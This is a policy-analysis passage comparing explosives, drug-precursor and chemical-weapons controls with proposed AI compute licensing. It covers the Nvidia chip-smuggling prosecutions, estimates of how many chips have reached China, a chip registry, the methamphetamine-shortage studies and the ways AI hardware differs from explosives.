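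The official inquiry concluded in 2012 that the security service could have become aware of Breivik before the attacks if it had worked better and looked more widely, but did not find that it could and should have prevented them. That seems fair, because a $20 purchase is weak evidence and most of the people on the list were presumably harmless. But Breivik had also lawfully bought a pistol and a semi-automatic rifle, so an officer who compared the list with the firearms register would have had a reason to look at him more closely. The reporting system had produced his name, and the failure came at the next step, when someone needed to spend an hour checking each name.

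Most of the sales that supplied Islamic State, by contrast, gave nobody a reason to file a report. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, spent 20 months examining more than 700 components of the group's bombs in Iraq and Syria. It reported in 2016 that 51 companies in 20 countries had made, sold or handled them. Using batch numbers and other markings, its investigators traced many items from the manufacturer to a distributor in the region, often in Turkey or Iraq. These sales were lawful, and the investigators found no evidence that the companies had dealt directly with Islamic State. The last buyer they could identify was usually a small trader who had bought ordinary commercial goods such as fertiliser and resold them.

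This kind of tracing can show governments which markets to watch, but it comes too late to stop the bombs that supplied the evidence. A trader who sells a few sacks to each of many customers may never see a suspicious order. Only someone who could add up sales across the region would notice that a town was buying far more than its farms could use.

### From warning letter to prison

ATF normally begins with a warning letter, then holds a formal meeting with a supervisor, and seeks to revoke the licence only if violations continue. Before recommending revocation, its staff consider the licensee's history, the severity of the violations, the danger to the public and whether the licensee broke the rules wilfully, which includes showing "plain indifference" to a known duty. ATF made 4,324 compliance inspections in fiscal year 2011, and about 15% of them found violations. It usually seeks revocation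 in 3% of inspections that find violations, which would have meant about 20 licences that year, out of some 10,600.

Supervisors can also order a recall inspection, and ATF did about 150 of these that year. ATF cannot fine a business for breaching the explosives regulations, which would be a step between a stern meeting and closing the business. Criminal law covers the serious cases, and dealing in explosives without a licence carries up to ten years in prison.

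Revocation deters a quarry that wants to keep blasting. It has no effect on a company that has already closed, as ATF found with the missing records, or on a front company, whose owners expect to abandon it. A US attorney described Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty to smuggling chips, as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to the public radio station KEDT (2025). The owners of such a company can replace it for the cost of registering another. To deter them, the government has to imprison them, confiscate the proceeds and ban them from serving as a responsible person at any other licensee.

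### The smuggling prosecutions

The Justice Department announced five prosecutions between November 2025 and October 2026 over Nvidia chips bound for China. The figures in the table come from the department's press releases.

| Case | People charged | Hardware | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, November 2025 | 4 | 400 A100 chips exported; two further shipments stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China |
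| Houston, December 2025 | 3, and one company | H100 and H200 chips exported, or nearly so | At least $160 million |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | 3 | Servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion sold, of which at least $510 million went to China |
| Georgia, March 2026 | 3 | 750 servers ordered; none delivered | About $170 million |
| Los Angeles, October 2026 | 1 | Servers shipped through third countries | Over $300 million |

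In the Tampa case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a front company that never took part in a property deal. Officers stopped ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips before they left for China. The Houston investigation led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 and faced up to ten years in prison. The Wire China reported that the two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty. It also noted that many of the chips were a model that the government, on the day it announced the case, had decided to let companies sell to China.

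Greg Lui, the Los Angeles defendant, owns a technology company. An FBI official alleged that he had sold the equipment to the Chinese government (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The paperwork listed the destination as Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. Lui could receive up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

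Press reports count these cases differently. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) counts four cases, 11 people and $974 million. EconoTimes counts five cases and 14 defendants because it includes the Georgia case, which Dennis left out. Adding that case's three defendants to Dennis's count gives 14 people, or 15 defendants if Hao Global is counted as one.

The $974 million is harder to defend because it combines different kinds of amounts. It includes attempted exports in the Houston case, payments rather than the value of hardware in the Tampa case, and only the part of the Super Micro sales that prosecutors specifically trace to China. Counting all of the Super Micro sales would raise the total to almost $3 billion. The Georgia order would add nothing to the value of diverted goods because the company never delivered it. By December 2026, the five cases had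 produced guilty pleas and judgments, and a court had excluded key evidence in one of them, but many of the allegations remained unproven.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers reached China. The accused include Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, whom the prosecutors called the "central figure". He is the first Nvidia employee known to face charges over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

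The Georgia case is the most encouraging because the private checks worked. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia (*Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*), the defendants ordered the servers in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company and certified that the servers were not going to China. The seller thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on an email about the compliance review, and noticed that one person who was copied ran a company based in China. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale collapsed, although the buyers had already paid more than $20 million.

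Two months later, one of the defendants approached the same seller on behalf of a second Thai company to buy another 500 servers. That deal failed too, but the arrests did not come until March 2026. US export law encourages sellers to report such approaches but does not generally require it. Under a rule like the EU's, which covers attempted purchases, officials would have learned of the first order in early 2024 and could have warned other sellers.

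### How many chips have reached China

Prosecutions reveal only detected smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most thorough estimate of the total. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median is enough for 13 data centres the size of the example site and equals about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

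Epoch AI reached this figure by combining simulated results from two methods. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales and got about 700,000.

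The two methods' estimates overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but each method depends on a guess. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggled computing power is discovered, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered rates from 10% to 80% plausible, though a note to the same study gives the upper limit as 60%. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in its table of alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the 136,000 accelerators the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia later found at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that it diverted none.

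Earlier estimates are lower. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* described the trade as limited but likely to grow. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate to a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's total for the same period is higher largely because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer, faster models. The three estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed its assumptions about dealers.

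Public records document far less. The investigative group C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It also identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents. The figures are a useful minimum, but the chips they cover would fill only a small fraction of one large data centre.

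None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The enforcement agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security has to detect this trade as well as process licence applications for thousands of other products. In fiscal year 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of $191 million, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. Super Micro's sales to a single customer were worth more than ten times what the bureau spends in a year. In 2025 one export control officer, based in Singapore, covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia.

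ATF investigators inspect licensees in the United States and have a legal right to enter their premises. Export control officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security work abroad and need the host government's consent. More money would let them visit more data centres, but they would still need that consent.

A domestic compute regulator would have an easier task than ATF. If licences were required from 760 H100s upward, it might oversee hundreds of sites and could inspect any of them, whereas ATF has 10,600 licensees. But it would also need enough staff to read reports from chipmakers, sellers and cloud companies. As the Norwegian tip showed, reports that are easy to file can create a great deal of work for the agency that receives them.

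### What a smuggler stands to gain

Smuggled chips in China sell for between 1.5 and 2 times the manufacturer's price, by Epoch AI's estimate. One of the Georgia defendants wrote in a draft message to potential partners that the business brought in "millions of dollars in profits per order". If V is the purchase price, r the resale price as a multiple of it and p the chance of paying the maximum fine of 2V, the expected profit before other costs is:

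(r − 1)V − 2pV

A smuggler breaks even on average when p = (r − 1)/2, where p is the chance of paying the maximum fine, which is twice the purchase price, and r is the resale price divided by the purchase price. Suppose someone buys 760 H100s for $22.8 million. Reselling them at 1.5 times the purchase price brings a profit of $11.4 million, and the fine could reach $45.6 million. The chance of paying that fine would have to be 25% to cancel the profit. If the chips resold for twice the purchase price, the chance would have to be 50%.

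Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25%, which would put the smuggler at the lower break-even point, overstates the risk of punishment because it counts all smuggled computing power that is discovered, including through newspaper reports that lead to no charges. A front company may have no money to pay a fine, and courts and officials seldom impose the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, then the bureau's largest standalone penalty, for supplying about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. The penalty was 27% of the value of the goods, and a fine at that rate would not cancel a 50% mark-up even if every smuggler paid it.

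Two things still discourage diversion. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually uncover earlier deals, so the risk grows with each shipment. The threat of prison also deters people the authorities can reach, since few people would accept a one-in-four chance of a long sentence for a share of $11 million. It has less effect on organisers who stay abroad. One of the Super Micro defendants is still at large in Taiwan, according to EconoTimes.

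Raising the maximum penalty would therefore achieve less than making detection more likely and confiscating the proceeds. Export policy also affects how profitable smuggling is. Epoch AI links part of the rise in smuggling in 2025 to the US ban that April on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which had previously been legal.

### A chip registry

A registry would apply the marking and record-keeping rules for explosives to chips. The manufacturer would enter each accelerator's serial number before sale, and every later holder would record its location. Most importantly, the seller should remain responsible for a chip until the registry has checked the buyer's identity and the buyer has accepted the chip, just as a car's previous owner may keep receiving parking fines until the new owner registers it.

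Chips suit this treatment better than explosives do, because an accelerator survives use and its built-in key can confirm its identity. The example site would need only 50,000 entries, which fit easily in an ordinary database.

Such a registry could have helped in the Megaspeed case. The gap between the 136,000 accelerators imported and the 86,000 found is 50,000, the size of the example site. The other accelerators may have been in storage or lawfully resold. With a registry, officials could have asked Megaspeed for the serial numbers and locations of those 50,000 and checked a sample, without waiting for Nvidia's count or for journalists to compare it with trade records.

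A front company could still register honestly, take delivery and disappear. The record would lead to the last lawful holder, as a trace of stolen dynamite does, but that company would be gone. One remedy is to require a bond from buyers without a track record, as customs authorities do for some goods in transit. A new company buying 760 H100s might deposit $11.4 million, the smuggler's profit in the example above, and get it back a year later if inspectors found the chips still in place. At 8% interest, the deposit would cost an honest buyer about $900,000, or 4% of the price of the chips. That is a real burden on start-ups, so the regulator should waive the bond for those that rent space in a data centre whose licensed operator accepts responsibility for the hardware.

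A registry would have little effect on chips that have already reached China. Epoch AI notes that selling them there is not illegal, so Chinese dealers would have no reason to consult an American database. The registry would also take years to cover chips sold before it began, unless the law required existing owners to register them. A compute licence could impose that requirement on domestic owners by making registration a condition.

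### Loss reports and rewards

Mandatory loss reports are the easiest part of explosives law to copy. An owner of servers would have 24 hours from discovering a theft to tell the regulator and the police. Ordinary stock discrepancies should have a longer deadline, perhaps a week, because technicians move servers between racks and a missing machine is often in the repair room.

A duty to report missing chips would make dishonest owners easier to prosecute, even though they would not report their own sales. To convict someone of smuggling, prosecutors have to show where the chips went and what the accused knew, which may require evidence from several countries. With a reporting duty, an inspector who finds 300 fewer chips than the register lists has immediate evidence of an offence. The owner must then show that the chips left lawfully or admit to having failed to report them. The police in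 Singapore had no such duty to rely on when they investigated Megaspeed. Penalties should rise with the number of missing chips, since smugglers would treat a small fixed fine as a business expense.

ATF and the explosives manufacturers' trade association have offered rewards of several thousand dollars for information about particular thefts. For chips, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. For a $300 million penalty like Seagate's, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million.

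Large rewards make sense because smuggling chips takes many people. Any of those who order the servers, store them, prepare the paperwork or arrange the freight might talk. In Georgia, one defendant told another to remove all references to China from the message meant to recruit partners, and learned that other people had already heard similar information. But a reward based on fines would not work against a front company that cannot pay one, so the programme would need a fund built up from penalties on larger companies. The programme would also attract false and speculative claims, which the bureau would need investigators to sort through.

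## Whether explosives and precursor controls have reduced harm

The number of licences issued or shipments stopped does not measure whether fewer people come to harm. The best evidence of that comes from drug precursors. When US authorities shut down two large suppliers in 1995, methamphetamine became scarce and related hospital admissions halved, but the market had largely recovered within 18 months. No study has found such a clear effect for explosives. Chemical weapons inspectors have watched states destroy enormous stockpiles, but a few governments have continued to use chemical weapons.

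### Rare attacks, late laws and switching

Large bomb attacks are too rare for a simple count to show much about whether controls work. The United States has not had one since the truck bombings in New York in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). Smaller bombs followed in Boston in 2013 and in New York and New Jersey in 2016. Suppose large attacks happen at random, once every ten years on average. The chance of 20 years without one is then e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%. If a new law halved the rate, the chance would rise to e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. Twenty years without a large attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the law worked.

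The timing of new laws also makes their effects hard to measure. The US and the EU both tightened their rules after waves of attacks, and an unusually violent period tends to give way to a quieter one whatever the government does, so a fall in attacks can make a useless law look effective. However, the EU's first precursor regulation took effect just as Islamic State was gaining strength, so a rise in bombings after that does not prove that the regulation failed.

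If one chemical becomes scarce, offenders may also switch to another, or attack with a knife, a gun or a lorry instead. A study that counts only bombs made from the controlled chemical will then make the control look successful even if just as many people die.

Drug markets are easier to study because so many people use drugs. Hospitals, police forces and laboratories produce figures every month, so researchers can see a shortage and its effects within weeks.

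### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Illegal methamphetamine makers depend on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which drug companies use in cold medicines. These chemicals are hard to produce without a large industrial plant. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the *Oregonian* newspaper.

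In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) closed two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors used by illegal drug makers nationwide. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) traced what happened next using official records, many from California.

| Measure | Change during the shortage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
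| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people arrested also fell, by 55%. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime, which counts against the common belief that the drug causes much of this crime.

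This before-and-after study had no unaffected region for comparison, because the shortage was nationwide. The evidence is still persuasive, because several independent measures changed sharply soon after the closures and then changed back. If admissions halved at once and recovered in a straight line over 18 months, closing the two companies prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions, which is a large but temporary benefit.

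### Limits on cold medicines

Congress passed four laws on methamphetamine precursors between 1988 and 2000. After each one, makers turned to a source the law had left unregulated (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, 2013). By 2004, many small laboratories relied on cold medicines from shops. Thirty-five states then limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines out of customers' reach. Most of these states also required identification. Federal limits followed in 2006.

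The states acted on different dates, which gave researchers the comparison groups that the 1995 study lacked. Dobkin and colleagues compared the change in states that had introduced limits with the change over the same months in states that had not, so that nationwide trends would cancel out. D'Este examined the same restrictions using county-level records from the DEA and the FBI. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter 2010 Mississippi law that required a prescription. They compared the state with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other states whose earlier figures had resembled its own.

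| Study | Illegal laboratories | Price of the drug | Drug use and crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobkin and colleagues | Down 36% | No rise found | No significant change in positive drug tests or drug arrests |
| D'Este | Down 37% | Brief rise | Arrests for selling down 23%; property and violent crime down 8% to 16% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Fewer small laboratories | No effect found | Little effect on use expected |

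All three studies found fewer laboratories, so that decline is well established. It is a benefit because the laboratories poison their surroundings. The studies' conclusions about the wider harm differ. Dobkin and colleagues found that the limits affected small laboratories most, so domestic production fell by only about 25%, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. They estimated drug use from tests of employees and hospital patients, who may not resemble the heaviest users. D'Este argues that the limits stopped some people from moving into heavier drug abuse and the crime that goes with it. That could be true even if overall use hardly changed, but a brief rise in price is weak evidence for it, so the fall in crime is not well established.

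Methamphetamine use and laboratory incidents declined for a few years after the precursor limits took effect, but use later rose. The share of Americans who had taken methamphetamine in the past year increased by 195% between 2010 and 2018, according to the medical review *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. This trend alone doesn't show whether the limits reduced use, which might have risen further without them.

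In a 2011 systematic review of methamphetamine precursor controls, McKetin and colleagues found ten studies that met their standards, covering 15 interventions, all in North America. Seven of the interventions reduced supply or use, by between 12% and 77%. Two of the largest effects followed the closure of rogue pharmaceutical companies. Where controls had no effect, makers could usually get the chemicals elsewhere or dealers could import the finished drug.

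This pattern explains why the 1995 effect was large but brief. Thousands of illegal makers had depended on two companies for their material and could not replace that much of it in a few weeks. But their customers still wanted the drug, so anyone who found a new source could make a lot of money. Sales limits in shops, by contrast, mainly affected people who made small amounts, which larger producers abroad could easily replace. Dobkin and colleagues warn against using the 1995 results to predict the effects of ordinary enforcement, because the shortage was probably among the largest and most sudden in any developed country in 40 years.

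Governments are still closing gaps in these controls one at a time. In November 2026, two committees of the European Parliament voted 85 to four for tighter rules on drug precursors. The rules would require online marketplaces to check a seller's authorisation before publishing a listing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

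### Explosives in the United States

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the Safe Explosives Act, which extended the federal permit requirement to all buyers in 2003. Comparing the number of bombings before and after that date would be unreliable, because a change in the total could reflect a change in how bombings were counted. The FBI and ATF kept separate, incomplete databases of bombings until 2004, when the Attorney General ordered them to merge the two.

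Theft counts are not much more helpful for judging whether the controls work. GAO reported 205 thefts and losses in about three years, or roughly 65 a year. With so few, chance alone could make one year's count differ from another's by about a third. If a law prevented one theft in five, the effect would probably go undetected for several years.

The permit requirement also leaves out materials that many bombers use. Most US explosives incidents involve commercial explosives, black powder, smokeless powder or the filling of fireworks, according to the National Academies, perhaps because these are easy to buy legally. Sport shooters need no federal permit for smokeless powder or for up to 50 pounds of black powder. The law could therefore have kept dynamite from criminals without much effect on the number of bombings.

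The National Academies compared four ways to control retail sales of precursors: a ban, a licence, a register of purchases, and existing rules with more training and reporting. Their committee relied on qualitative judgement and could not identify a clearly best option. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security analyse the options more rigorously before anyone chose one.

### Switching after fertiliser controls

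The clearest examples of switching come from armed conflicts. In Northern Ireland, officials restricted individual chemicals in response to particular bombs, but the National Academies found that the Provisional IRA changed its methods and went on causing as much damage as before. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, and insurgents responded by smuggling it in and using other materials. The number of roadside bombs there rose in both 2010 and 2011, but the war was also intensifying, so these counts do not show what the ban achieved.

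The National Academies concluded that a rule covering only one chemical, such as the unfinished US rule on ammonium nitrate, could not reduce the threat enough. They ranked 28 chemicals in three groups, with ten in the highest. They also pointed out that a longer list would not close the gap in controls on exploding target kits, which American shops sell for shooting practice. The attacker in New York and New Jersey in 2016 used such kits. No federal agency has explicit authority over their sale, because the unmixed contents do not count as explosives.

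Controls can still be useful when bombers switch materials, because an inferior substitute may fail or take longer to prepare, and looking for one may attract attention. But nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Europe's precursor rules

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) contains the fullest evaluation of controls on explosives precursors. It covers the 2013 regulation, which applied from September 2014. The Commission concluded that the regulation had made precursors harder to get and helped prevent attacks, but it also reported that attacks using precursors, and deaths in those attacks, had increased significantly since 2013.

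The evidence that controls made precursors less available is reasonably consistent. Twelve national authorities, 70% of those that reported on the regulation's effectiveness, said that members of the public could get noticeably less of these chemicals. In one country that had seen many attempts at misuse, police cases involving precursors fell by a third. But restricted products remained easy to buy online, and shops had trouble telling professional buyers from everyone else.

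The evidence on attacks is much weaker. In 2015 a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police prevent an attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The Commission mentions several such cases, which show that reporting can work, but not how many attacks would have happened without the regulation. The evaluation had no comparison group and came too early to judge countries that had only recently adopted their rules. Only 24 of the 273 companies that the researchers approached answered the survey. The Commission was also evaluating its own law.

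Enforcement was also uneven. Thirteen authorities, 54% of those that answered a survey question about this, never rechecked whether licence holders still met the conditions (European Commission). The 2019 replacement regulation was meant to fix many of these faults. An evaluation of it was still under way in November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

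### Chemical weapons destroyed and used

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW had then verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes declared by its member states. The evidence for this result is stronger than for any other regime in this comparison, because inspectors watched the destruction and did not have to infer it from statistics. The work finished 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. The convention was also not the only cause, since the United States and the Soviet Union, which held most of the weapons, had already agreed in 1990 to destroy the bulk of them.

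Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after sarin had killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept some of its sarin programme. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Syria also turned to chlorine, which is on none of the convention's schedules because water companies and factories use it in huge amounts. OPCW investigators blamed the government for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018.

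Poisonings of individuals are even harder to prevent, because they require so little material. In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. Most governments blame North Korea, which has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The novichok attack in Salisbury followed less than six months later.

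Chemical warfare is much rarer than in the 1980s, when Iraqi gas caused tens of thousands of casualties. The Chemical Weapons Convention probably helped by removing stockpiles and making it shameful to own them. But the end of the Cold War and of the Iran–Iraq war would have reduced the danger anyway, so this before-and-after comparison can't show how much the treaty contributed. The treaty has worked best with governments that were willing to give up their weapons.

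### What the controls cost

The European Commission's best estimates were that the 2013 regulation cost companies €17.3 million a year for training staff (range €4.6 million to €29.9 million) and €232 million a year for reporting suspicious purchases (range €96 million to €368 million). One recent attack had cost more than €100 million, so on these figures the regulation would pay for itself if it prevented two or three such attacks a year.

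The estimated cost of reporting looks too high. A European country with 5 million people had received about 150 reports of suspicious purchases, thefts and losses since the regulation began. At that rate, the whole EU would produce about 5,000 reports a year at most, and each would cost at least €45,000 if the estimate were right. Either the few companies that answered overstated the work, or staff spend most of the time watching for suspicious customers and very little of it writing reports.

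The controls hardly reduced lawful sales. Members of the public had accounted for only about 1.5% of the market by value, and companies reported no significant losses. Some users adapted, such as hunters in one country who had bleached their trophies with strong hydrogen peroxide and found after a ban that a weaker solution worked. Across the EU, people applied for fewer than 1,000 licences in total and received fewer than 500. Fees ranged from nothing to €45, and decisions took between 28 days and three months. The share of applications approved ranged from 1% to 86% across countries, which suggests that the variation came more from officials than from applicants.

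American buyers of cold medicine bore a larger burden, mostly in inconvenience. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical products with different prices and restrictions. They valued the inconvenience of needing a prescription at roughly $14 a box and of having to ask at the counter at roughly $10. Many manufacturers had also replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which shops could sell freely. In 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine does not clear a blocked nose when taken by mouth. Compliance budgets do not count the loss to the millions of customers who avoided the restrictions by buying a medicine that did not work.

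Inspectors' time is a minor expense by comparison. At the averages given earlier, the OPCW's 179 visits to Schedule 2 and unscheduled plants in 2024 took about 1,850 inspector-days on site. Eight or nine people could do that much work in a year, not counting travel and reports.

### The delay a compute regime could expect

The methamphetamine studies give a rough idea of how much a compute licensing regime might delay an unlicensed developer. Suppose a developer plans to buy 50,000 smuggled accelerators at an even rate over 18 months. At the start, the authorities close the dealers who supply half of them, and the black market then recovers steadily over the 18 months, as the drug market did. The developer ends the period with 37,500 accelerators and needs another four and a half months to get the rest. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 79 days on 37,500 accelerators, instead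 of 59 on 50,000.

A delay of that size could matter in a field that changes every few months, but it would not stop the developer permanently. The authorities would also have to find and close the next dealers. Limits on small purchases would probably achieve less. If they worked like the cold-medicine laws, they would reduce the number of small unlicensed clusters but have little effect on the total amount of unlicensed computing.

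Lawful owners would also face delays unless they applied during construction. At the rental price used earlier, even a 28-day wait, the shortest among the European licensing offices, would cost the owner of the finished example site about $67 million.

A legislature could also make the effects of compute licensing easier to judge than those of the Safe Explosives Act. It could require owners to register their chips a year before licensing began, which would provide a baseline. It could then introduce the licence on different dates for data centres of different sizes, so that researchers could compare data centres already covered with those not yet covered, as they did with the American states.

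## Where AI compute differs from explosives and chemicals

Explosives and precursor rules are based on the assumptions that a small amount of the material can kill, that many firms can supply it, that it can be used only once, and that the main danger comes from people who should never have had it. AI accelerators differ on every point. The first two differences make compute easier to control than fertiliser, and most of the rest make it harder.

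### Large quantities and few makers

Explosives officials have to care about small sales. Breivik's bomb fitted in a van, and he came to the notice of Norwegian customs through a $20 purchase. Training an advanced AI model, by contrast, takes industrial quantities of hardware. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy all 50,000 accelerators at the example site for 59 days, and would take about 1,000 years on a single server with eight accelerators. A regulator worried about new frontier models can therefore leave small buyers alone.

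Few companies make advanced AI hardware, and a few also own most of it. As of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips, and Ansari thinks all hardware-level governance depends on that concentration. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned about 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself. A law that applied only to chip dealers would miss those chips, so licensing would also have to cover factories or owners.

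Other suppliers are growing fast from a small base. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips now make up more than half of the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's newest, so the 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, puts the share at 2% in 2027.

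SemiAnalysis is more bullish in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. It expects China's main chipmaker, SMIC, to raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if Huawei got all of it. The two views are compatible, because a finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit.

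A small share of Nvidia's output is still a lot of computing power. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill 17 copies of the example site, each able to complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in two months. Huawei's immature software makes that harder in practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia. Still, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about memory. The whole world had about 20 million in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei has also been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. The concentration of supply gives regulators strong control over the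 very largest training runs for the rest of the decade, but weaker control over runs of a fixed size, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### Chips last for years

A quarry that can no longer buy explosives soon runs out, so officials can do much of their work at the point of sale. If all sales of accelerators stopped tomorrow, the 20 million H100-equivalents already installed, enough for 400 example sites, would keep working. With accelerators from a single purchase, the example site could complete 31 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in five years.

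A compute licence would therefore have to cover possession for as long as the chips work, including chips bought before the law took effect. Better training methods also let old chips produce more capable models every year, whereas dynamite does not grow more powerful in storage. A cluster too small to be a concern in 2026 could therefore become one by 2029 without adding any chips.

### Copies of a trained model

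Recovering stolen dynamite takes it away from the thief, but a trained model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes an open model with 72 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 144 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could cross a 100-gigabit network link in about 12 seconds. Two H100s have enough memory to run the model. Its developers have published it for anyone to download and cannot recall the downloaded copies.

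Revoking a chip licence would stop further training but would not retrieve a finished model. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that governments can limit who builds advanced models by controlling chips, but think it nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading afterwards. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Vermeer similarly found that the controls that worked best on other technologies in the past mostly applied to physical things.

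A licence can still help before anyone copies a model, by setting security standards for the weights and requiring a decision about whether to publish them. Chips also limit what a thief can do with a copy. Two H100s can serve a few users, but running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. This limit gives more protection against someone trying to attack thousands of computer networks at the same time, who would need a lot of hardware, than against someone seeking the answer to one dangerous question, who would need very little.

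### Falling compute requirements

Unlike chemical thresholds, compute thresholds become outdated, partly because better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.
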